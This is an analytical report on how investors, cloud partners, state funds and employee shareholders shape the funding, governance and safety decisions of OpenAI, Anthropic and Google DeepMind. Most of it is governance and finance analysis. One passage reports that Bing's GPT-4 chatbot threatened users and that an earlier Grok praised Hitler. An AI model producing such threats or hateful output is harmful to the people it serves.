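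Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, agree that the need for money can make mission guardians too timid. Mission guardians are people whom investors did not choose and who can put a company's purpose ahead of returns. But Fried and Reiter also warn that guardians who answer to nobody may wreck the company and the investment with it. Investors who fear this have a reason to demand protection before they invest, and OpenAI's investors had just seen its nonprofit board dismiss Sam Altman.

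### The conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI needed cash when it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. It expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. It was also an unusual investment, because a nonprofit controlled the business and investors' returns were capped.

The new investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at $157 billion. They invested through debt that would convert into a little over 4% of the shares. Unusually, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* reports that in that case they could instead try to negotiate a larger stake for the same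 money.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made a larger sum depend on the same change. It is also OpenAI's partner in the Stargate data centre project, so it is not a purely financial investor. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms of a deal worth up to $40 billion, of which co-investors were to supply about $10 billion. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April 2025. A second payment would be $30 billion if, by the end of the year (with some allowance for early 2026), OpenAI had reorganised how it divided its profits, and $10 billion if it had not. So $20 billion depended on the restructuring, which was half the total and four times the loss OpenAI had expected for 2024.

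OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, a year before the refund deadline and about two months before SoftBank's deadline. On 26 December, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

These are the clearest cases of investors using conditional funding to change a frontier lab, and they support much of Weiss's argument. The investors had no board majority, but they required a legal change by a set date, and OpenAI had a great deal to lose if it missed the deadline. Neither published condition mentions a model, a release date or a safety budget. The investors asked for a change in what they would earn, which could affect safety later by giving shareholders more to gain from growth.

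It is also hard to say how much of the outcome the conditions caused. OpenAI's management wanted the restructuring too and had promised it to investors, so the terms partly penalized breaking that promise. Public officials also shaped the result. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions under which "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept formal control and SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank, at least, seems to have cared more about the economic terms than about who chose the directors.

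SoftBank's next investment came with much weaker conditions. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion, up from $260 billion a year earlier. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three payments of $10 billion, due on the first of April, July and October, subject only to customary closing conditions. The money still arrived in stages, but OpenAI did not have to reach a goal before each payment. The dates may have suited SoftBank more than OpenAI, since SoftBank expected to finance the investment with bridge loans at first.

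### When a lab can choose its investors

OpenAI had some leverage of its own even in 2024. It reportedly asked investors in that year's round not to back its competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2024), a request that could have made fundraising harder for Anthropic. Investors who wanted a refund clause were thus also competing for a place in the round.

Competition among investors undermines Weiss's second premise, that a lab cannot easily replace them. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of recent deals, describes founders of the most sought-after AI companies asking for board majorities, shares with ten votes each and vetoes of their own. Some let investors veto a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their investment. Others negotiate two rounds at once, with a higher price fixed for the second. Investors then commit to the second round before they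 can see how the company uses the first payment, which removes much of the point of staged financing.

Goodwin stresses that these terms appear only in a narrow part of the market and that ordinary startups still accept standard investor protections. Most frontier labs have been in that narrow part. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and, by Mowshowitz's figures, still held all but $10 billion of it, so no financial investor could have stopped its work that autumn by withholding money.

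If every fund that can invest a large sum expects rapid growth, a lab can turn down the most demanding one and still feel pressure from the rest. A high valuation also creates pressure, even when no investor makes a threat, because those who bought at $730 billion need the company to become worth much more. In February 2026, the month Anthropic raised $30 billion, Dario Amodei spoke of "incredible commercial pressure" at the company. Such pressure can come from customers and competitors too, so plentiful capital weakens only the part that comes from investors.

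### When investors want caution

Investors may also want a lab to slow down, for purely financial reasons. Weiss notes that a large technology company can absorb the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow an unsafe product, but a startup may not survive them.

Weiss gives the example of a company worth $100 million that is considering a safety feature. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. The average is $105 million. An investor who owns half the company gains $2.5 million on average, and so should support the feature even if they don't care about the public.

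A cap on returns can reverse this. If the same investor can receive at most $50 million, the good outcome pays $50 million and the bad one $45 million, so the feature costs that investor $2.5 million on average. OpenAI introduced its caps partly to make investors less eager for profit at the expense of safety, but in a case like this they would have made investors less willing to pay for safety. The effect depends on the cap being close to what the investor expects to receive, however, and OpenAI's earliest investors could make up to 100 times their money.

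Funds also have a reputation to protect. They want the next promising founder to choose them, so they almost never sue founders. Weiss reports that many avoid criticising founders publicly, and that some are reluctant to do so even in board meetings. A fund that forced a lab to release a model would risk becoming known for it. This reluctance to confront founders also makes funds poor supervisors of a reckless one, because a director who won't criticise the chief executive over a missed sales target is unlikely to do so over a safety test.

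Investors who are cautious for financial reasons only need to prevent harm that would hurt the company financially. They have a good reason to prevent a scandal over a chatbot that harms children, because the victims can identify the company and sue it. They have much less financial reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe that is very unlikely in any one year, that might be hard to trace to one lab, or that would cause many times more damage than the lab could pay for.

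### Anthropic's investor-elected director

The investors' seat on Anthropic's board dates from the $450 million round that Spark Capital led in May 2023. Holders of voting preferred shares elected the director, who in October 2026 was Spark's Yasmin Razavi. An earlier charter called these shareholders the "Electing Preferred Holders" but, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, did not make clear who they were.

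One director in seven cannot win a vote alone, but under the earlier consent rule, matters on a private list needed the approval of either this director or 61% of the board. Without this director's approval, a five-seat board needed four votes, so three members chosen by the trust would have had a majority but still been one vote short. A seven-seat board needed five votes, one more than the trust's full four. The choice of 61%, just above three-fifths, was very likely deliberate.

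The rule was weaker than a veto, because the other directors could proceed without the investors' director if enough of them agreed. How much it mattered for safety depends on which decisions were on the private list. That list may have resembled the one in the National Venture Capital Association's model agreement for American startups, where the decisions for the investors' director include hiring or dismissing executives, changing the company's main business, and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. If Anthropic's list was similar, the trust's directors could not have dismissed Amodei by themselves.

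When loops examined the structure in early October 2026, the agreement containing the list was still private. So was a voting agreement that the trust appears to be a party to, which might have required it to choose directors in a certain way. The charter alone is therefore not enough to determine how much power the investors had before the listing.

Under the structure in Anthropic's October prospectus, investors will have no separate right to a board seat after the listing. Every seat outside the trust's control will be filled by a general vote, in which the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes. Razavi, or anyone else from a venture fund, would therefore need the founders' support to win a seat.

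### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money, often from oil and gas. Unlike a venture fund, it has no ten-year deadline and can wait out a long delay, which might make it more tolerant of caution. But the government that owns it may want things from a lab that a pension fund does not, such as data centres on its territory, early access to models or influence in Washington. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2024) lists Abu Dhabi's MGX among the investors in OpenAI's 2024 round.

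Anthropic was slower to accept such money. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, according to CNBC. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He said he was not happy that the returns would probably enrich dictators, but he thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

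Amodei's defence was that an investor could provide money without gaining control. Anthropic had opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf because an authoritarian government with such computers on its soil could use them for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. A purely financial stake, he argued, would give the government only a return. He acknowledged that an investor who might join the next round has some soft power over the company, and that a lab that refused to grant any might not be able to raise the largest sums. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions and refusing if investors asked for more influence.

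This is close to Weiss's account of staged financing, and it came from a lab's chief executive, who was explaining a difficult decision to his own employees. It is probably better evidence that labs feel this pressure than anything in the published contracts, but it does not show that a Gulf fund ever asked Anthropic to change a safety decision.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026 Singapore's state fund GIC was one of two leads on the $30 billion round, and MGX was one of the co-leads. Anthropic's announcements mentioned no board seat, data centre or special access for any of these funds. That fits the purely financial stake Amodei had described, although investors can also agree terms in private letters.

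American law gives foreign state funds another reason to remain passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, a board observer or access to unpublished technical information. A fund that asks for none of these can usually invest with much less scrutiny. The rules make formal control by a foreign government unlikely, but they do little to limit the soft power that worried Amodei, which depends on whether the lab will need the fund's money again.

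## Corporate partners that also invest

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own large stakes in labs that rent computers from them, sell models through their clouds and compete with their AI products. Such companies are called strategic investors. A venture fund needs its shares in a lab to rise in value, but a cloud company can profit from a lab whose shares don't rise, as long as the lab keeps renting its computers.

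### How a partner's interests differ from a fund's

In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report by 陆 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If Amazon kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit (an invented figure), it would earn $30 billion from this spending. That is more than the full $25 billion investment, so Amazon could make money overall even if its Anthropic shares became worthless.

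Similar arithmetic applies to smaller decisions. Suppose a partner owns a fraction *s* of a lab and keeps a fraction *m* of its sales as profit. If the lab spends one more dollar with the partner and gets *v* dollars of value from it, the partner gains

*m* − *s*(1 − *v*)

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If Amazon makes a 30% margin on the computing power it sells, it gains 15.4 cents from each dollar Anthropic wastes on it, which is 30 cents of profit minus a 14.6-cent loss on its stake. A fund with the same stake and nothing to sell would lose 14.6 cents. A supplier that also invests in a lab therefore has some reason to encourage it to buy more computing power than it needs. A lab with spare capacity will probably train and sell more models, though it could also run more safety experiments.

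At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, Amazon's stake is worth roughly $220 billion, far more than Amazon could plausibly earn from the cloud contracts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a net profit of $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains that came mainly from Anthropic. Amazon would be foolish to damage Anthropic for a few more chip orders.

Strategic investors may also own all or part of the lab's competitors. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons and $10 billion of its value moves to a rival. A fund that owns 14.6% of Anthropic loses $1.46 billion. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon also owns about 5% of OpenAI. If the rival is OpenAI, Amazon recovers $500 million of its loss through that stake. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and all of Google DeepMind, so if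 the value moves to Google DeepMind, Google loses $1.34 billion on its Anthropic shares and gains $10 billion on Google DeepMind.

So Google could in principle profit if Anthropic's caution lost it customers, although those customers might go to OpenAI instead. Google also might not want Anthropic to take precautions that regulators would then expect of Google.

### Amazon, Google and Class N

Anthropic gives its corporate partners nonvoting Class N shares, so they can invest without voting in its elections. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its shares, but it can sell them at a normal price because the buyer gets the vote.

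The 14.6% and 13.4% stakes are from the final prospectus and are calculated after counting the shares that Anthropic issued in the listing and the accompanying private sale. Zinner notes that the underwriters' extra shares reduce both figures slightly. Amazon was not among the buyers in that sale. It had built up its holding before then, partly by lending Anthropic money under notes that became shares at the listing.

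Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, three times as much as the seven founders. The restriction on their votes reduces their influence less than that stake suggests, because the founders' single share would carry 50.1% of the general vote even if every Class N share could vote. Amazon would then have only about 7%. The restriction would matter more if the founders' share ended, because Amazon and Google would then be the two largest voters if their Class N shares could vote.

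Nonvoting shares also help investors with competition law, because regulators look at whether an investor can influence a company's policy. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic and closed its inquiry. Four months later it closed an inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI because it thought Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained outright control.

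### The seven companies in the private sale

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies at the public offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that each company committed separately, so none was responsible for another's purchase.

| Buyer | Its business with Anthropic | Amount bought |
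|---|---|---|
| Google | Rents it cloud capacity and supplies its own AI chips, called TPUs | About $10 billion |
| AMD | Makes AI chips that it uses | $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom | Leases it computing equipment and offers to finance the rent | About $1 billion |
| Nvidia | Makes AI chips that it uses | Part of the remaining $12.5 billion or so |
| Microsoft | Rents it cloud capacity and sells its models | Part of the same remainder |
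| Micron | Makes memory chips for the industry | Part of the same remainder |
| TSMC Partners, an arm of TSMC | TSMC manufactures chips for the industry | Part of the same remainder |

Google and AMD had already promised about half of the money, $12.5 billion, if Anthropic met certain conditions, and they paid it early by buying shares. Before the sale, Google had promised Anthropic another $20 billion, of which $10 billion remains. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and half of that remains.

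This probably gave Anthropic more freedom, because it has the $12.5 billion whether or not it would have met the conditions, and the suppliers received non-voting shares in return. Only the remaining $12.5 billion under these two agreements still depends on future events.

### What supply contracts add

Anthropic's largest obligations to its partners are payments for computing power. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as each company delivers it.

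Fixed bills can push a lab to release a model early even if nobody asks it to. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, these costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. The ratio improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had ordered in advance, and it would worsen again if revenue stalled. Contracted bills of $70.7 billion a year come to about $17 billion over 90 days. Anthropic can afford that, and its older models would keep earning money during a delay, but managers will notice a bill of that size when they decide how long to test a model.

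The cloud companies lose less from a delay because the minimum payments continue, but they do lose some fees. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic pays them for those sales.

Some contracts make a delay easier for a lab to afford. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for its chips. According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. A lab short of money could therefore keep its computers running through a long pause, but it would owe its supplier much more afterwards.

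Anthropic also depends on computers it rents from a competitor, SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two rental agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either side can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. Even without owning Anthropic shares, SpaceX could therefore withdraw all of this capacity by the end of May, before much of Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives.

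Using several suppliers reduces each one's leverage over an AI company. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and can move work between them as prices change. But large training runs are harder to move than ordinary customer requests, and Amazon was still Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner" when Anthropic announced its funding round in May 2026.

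No public evidence shows a supplier using any of these rights to change a safety decision at Anthropic, but outsiders would find such influence hard to detect. Anthropic redacted the capacity figures that unlock Amazon's funding, so outsiders can't tell when the company is close to missing one. Its managers could also try to avoid upsetting a supplier that had made no request.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

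Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and by June 2026 it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. In the year to that month, it earned $24.1 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI, about twice what it had invested. That revenue is still growing, and Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports another $10 billion for the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

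After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth around $135 billion. The two companies also rewrote their contract and changed it again six months later. The table compares the terms they announced in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

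| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft may use them through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Microsoft may use them through 2032, without exclusive rights |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft may use them until experts verify AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| Other clouds | OpenAI must sell access for software developers through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | OpenAI may sell everything on any cloud, but products normally appear on Azure first |
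| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Continue until experts verify AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |

In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other companies. By June 2026 it was releasing its own models, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes it as able to compete directly with OpenAI.

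Two of the 2025 terms bear directly on safety. The first is that Microsoft's research rights cover models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research, so Microsoft might still have some right to a finished model that OpenAI decided was too dangerous to release. The announcement does not explain how the companies would handle such a case. The second is that OpenAI can now publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's permission.) The wording suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, which would be a rare case of an investor's contract limiting how a lab could release a model. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a restriction, since free copies would compete with the models it sold.

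Microsoft has used its position to get better commercial terms. By most accounts, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and billions of dollars from SoftBank depended on the restructuring, so Microsoft could ask for a good deal. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the coding company Windsurf fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract would have given it access to Windsurf's technology.

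Microsoft's power has limits. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's chips, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft gave up exclusivity. In its 2026 annual report, it warned its shareholders that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it works with. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning is consistent with what happened that spring.

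### What happens if OpenAI reaches AGI

OpenAI's original deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights only to technology developed before AGI. This looked like an important protection, because the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could withhold the most powerful systems from an investor.

The protection depended on who decided that AGI had arrived, and how. At first OpenAI alone could decide. Fortune (2025) reports that this caused tension because Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape the contract. By 2023 the companies had agreed on a narrower test, according to documents that The Information described. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) summarises the test as requiring OpenAI to have systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

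Profit is a poor measure of a system's safety. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little, and Microsoft would keep its rights to it under this definition. An ordinary but very popular product could meet the definition without being especially dangerous.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not publish what the guardrails were or who would judge them. The April 2026 changes made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. He seems to be correct about the most valuable rights, since a declaration of AGI no longer ends Microsoft's access to the models or its income from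 them. It may still end Microsoft's access to research methods, because the April announcement did not mention that term.

One safety advantage of losing the clause is that OpenAI no longer has a large financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft no longer has one to deny it, so both can discuss more honestly how capable a system is. The disadvantage is that OpenAI can't use the clause to withhold a very powerful system from Microsoft before 2032.

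### What partners learn, and Microsoft's observer seat

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). By then the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two labs and were developing AI models of their own.

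The staff found that the investments gave the cloud companies rights, of varying strength, to share in the labs' revenue, to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the labs' dealings with others. The labs also had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't get.

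These findings concern competition, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They also matter for safety, because a partner with early technical information can object to a release before it happens, while an ordinary shareholder usually hears about it afterwards. The same information could help a partner build a competing model, which gives a lab a reason to share less about its most advanced systems, including the results of safety tests. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the report's significance as uncertain, because the FTC carried out the study under President Biden and has since changed leadership.

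After Sam Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a board observer seat, which was a more direct source of information. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, writing to OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that Microsoft no longer needed the role.

Competition law was probably the bigger reason. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain were all examining the partnership, and a seat in the boardroom made it harder for Microsoft to argue that OpenAI was independent. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat but did not. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Microsoft could therefore no longer observe the board's discussions, but it kept its contract, its revenue and its access to OpenAI's managers.

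### Google's full ownership of DeepMind

Google has far more power over DeepMind, the London lab it bought in 2014, than any partner has over OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind's founders knew they were giving up control, and as part of the sale they reportedly got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win back some independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those that nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A review council made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

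DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. Google owned all the shares and funded the company, which lost £477 million in 2019. That year, DeepMind's parent also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology and probably many of the researchers. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, making a separation even harder.

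Promises to a wholly owned lab are also easy for the owner to change. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis was one of the two executives who signed the announcement, so the parent did not simply overrule the lab. But DeepMind had no outside body that could have objected.

Full ownership makes caution easier in some ways. DeepMind never has to persuade new investors to fund it, and Google's other businesses could pay for a long delay. Google can also apply one set of safety rules to the lab that builds a model and the products that use it. But Google decides whether to do any of this, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. By contrast, Google has no vote at Anthropic, though it supplies the company with a great deal of money and computing power.

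### Pressure for speed and power to demand checks

Partners most clearly want speed when they need a lab's model for their own product. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, hoping to take customers from Google. At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google "dance". Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for one, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

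OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. When a former OpenAI employee described the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it. This is the best-documented case of a strategic investor affecting a safety process at a frontier lab.

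A partner can also slow a release. Cloud companies choose which models to sell, and business customers will blame them if a model leaks data or produces abusive content. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft reportedly held back xAI's Grok 4 for further safety testing and at first offered it only to selected customers, after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler. Microsoft didn't need a stake in xAI to do this, because it ran the cloud service.

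These checks mostly cover harms that would embarrass the cloud company or expose it to lawsuits. They may catch offensive answers and weak protection of customers' data, but they are less likely to catch a danger that appears inside the lab during training, because the partner usually starts testing when the model is nearly ready to sell.

A cloud partner's refusal to offer a model also has less force now. While OpenAI had to sell through Azure, Microsoft could have kept a model away from many business customers by declining to offer it. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to take the same model to Amazon or Google, and Anthropic already sells through all three companies. Without exclusivity, a lab can more easily resist pressure from a partner, whether the partner wants a faster release or more tests. To keep its power to insist on checks, a partner would need to agree on them with the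 other cloud companies, which competition regulators might object to.

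## Employees who own shares

Like Amazon and Google, which supply computers that a lab needs, researchers and engineers have leverage because the lab needs their work. Labs pay most of these employees partly in shares, so an employee who thinks a model needs more testing may lose money if the lab delays its release.

### Options, restricted stock and tender offers

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes now. An employee who can buy at $10 makes $40 if the share is worth $50, and nothing if it is worth $10 or less. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share on a future date. They pay nothing for it, so it keeps some value unless the shares become worthless. Startups often begin with options and switch to restricted stock units as their shares become expensive. For years, OpenAI used its own version, "profit participation units",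 which entitled staff to part of its future profits.

Employees earn these awards by staying, a process called vesting. It typically takes four years, and those who leave within the first year get nothing. Anyone who leaves later keeps what has vested and loses the rest. People with vested options often have only about 90 days after leaving to buy the shares, and they may have to pay a large sum for shares they can't yet sell.

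Private companies usually restrict sales of their shares, so employees may hold valuable shares for years before they can sell any. Many companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company buy shares from employees. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic reportedly limited its first buyback, earlier that year, to people who had worked there for at least two years, and let each of them sell up to a fifth of their equity, with a maximum of $2 million.

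After a company lists on the stock market, most employees must wait for a lock-up to end before they can sell their shares whenever they like. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a set period, often 180 days, so that a rush of sales doesn't push the price down. Some shareholders can sell in the listing itself. Zinner reports that existing shareholders received about $2 billion this way when Anthropic listed.

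### What a delay costs an employee

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has 10,000 restricted stock units and 10,000 options to buy shares at $70, all about to vest. Suppose Anthropic then delays a model and its share price falls by 10% from $88.91, its closing price on 20 November 2026.

| | Value at $88.91 | Value at $80.02 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 restricted stock units | $889,100 | $800,190 | 10% |
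| 10,000 options at $70 | $189,100 | $100,190 | 47% |
| Both | $1,078,200 | $900,380 | 16% |

The engineer is about $178,000 worse off before tax. Options lose a larger part of their value because the engineer would still have to pay $70 for each share.

How much a delay costs the engineer also depends on when they can sell. If they can't sell for another five months and the price recovers by then, they lose nothing. They lose most when the delay comes just before a lock-up ends or a tender offer opens. A new recruit may even benefit from the fall, since companies often set share awards in dollars, and the same award then buys more shares.

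A delay can also protect the share price by preventing an accident. Suppose an accident would halve the price and the delay would be certain to prevent it. An employee who cares only about money and holds only restricted stock units should support the delay if the chance of an accident without it is above 20%. If the employee holds only the options, the chance would have to be above 47%, because the options can't fall below zero in value. Options therefore give staff more reason to risk an accident than shares do, at least when the exercise price is close to the market price.

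### A small vote and a larger threat

Employees' ordinary shares rarely give them much say over who runs a lab. Before Anthropic listed, holders of common stock elected two of its seven directors, according to loops. Both staff and founders usually own common stock, and the two directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei. Now that the company is listed, employees who together owned a tenth of the Class A shares would cast only about 5% of the general vote. At OpenAI the nonprofit foundation appoints the board, so employees can't elect any directors.

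Employees have much more influence through their work than through their shares. They can refuse to work on a particular project, as some Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a protest letter, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

Employees can also speak out together. In early 2026 nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. It later strengthened the deal's wording on domestic surveillance after criticism from both the public and staff.

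Employee shareholders' strongest threat is to leave, and that threat helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. It works best when many would leave at once and another company would hire them. A lab can usually survive one resignation, even that of a well-known researcher.

Employees' leverage may not last, because it depends on their being hard to replace. If Anthropic succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research, a walkout by researchers would do less damage than it would have in 2023, whether they wanted more caution or less.

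### The "superstakeholder" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that labs have protected themselves against the wrong people. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies gradually give up their social aims.

In Hart and Zingales's example, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it dirtier but more profitable. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but no single shareholder's decision will determine the outcome, so none of them feels responsible and they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can.

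OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening their shareholders. The Harvard chapter argues that this left the labs exposed to their own staff and suppliers, in four steps:

1. A young lab can't afford to pay scarce researchers what they could demand in cash, so it pays them partly in shares.
2. Shares give staff a very large gain if a risky strategy succeeds. Employees on a salary alone would normally prefer a stable company, because they fear losing their jobs, but skilled AI developers can easily find new ones.
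3. Unlike ordinary shareholders, staff can cripple the company by leaving.
4. Rules that protect a board from shareholders' votes and lawsuits don't protect it from a walkout.

The chapter calls people in this position "superstakeholders". It includes Microsoft, as both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it.

The chapter's main evidence is the staff revolt at OpenAI. It also notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two employee share sales about a year apart, a gain of about 176% (the chapter mistakenly says nearly 300%). When the board dismissed Altman, investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. Staff had an obvious financial reason to want Altman back, but they also had other reasons, including loyalty and anger at how the board had acted. The chapter concedes that it can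 only speculate about what drove the events.

The argument that AI labs need to pay employees in shares has become weaker since 2025, because Anthropic could now afford to pay much more in cash. But a researcher who expects the shares to triple in value might turn down a cash offer and join a competitor that offers shares, so even a rich lab can't easily stop offering them.

One of the chapter's proposed remedies is to tie some pay to safety. A lab could grant performance share units, which turn into more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the lab met its targets. The chapter gives two reasons why this might fail. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great power over pay and may set easy targets. Research cited in the chapter found that executives almost always met environmental and social targets. Second, three years is too short if the harm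 takes ten years to appear. The chapter suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust should measure safety, which would help with the easy targets but not with the delay.

The chapter also discusses paying staff in cash borrowed from investors who care about the lab's mission. The lab might not have to repay such a loan if it met its social goals. According to the chapter, there are probably too few of these investors to fund a frontier lab.

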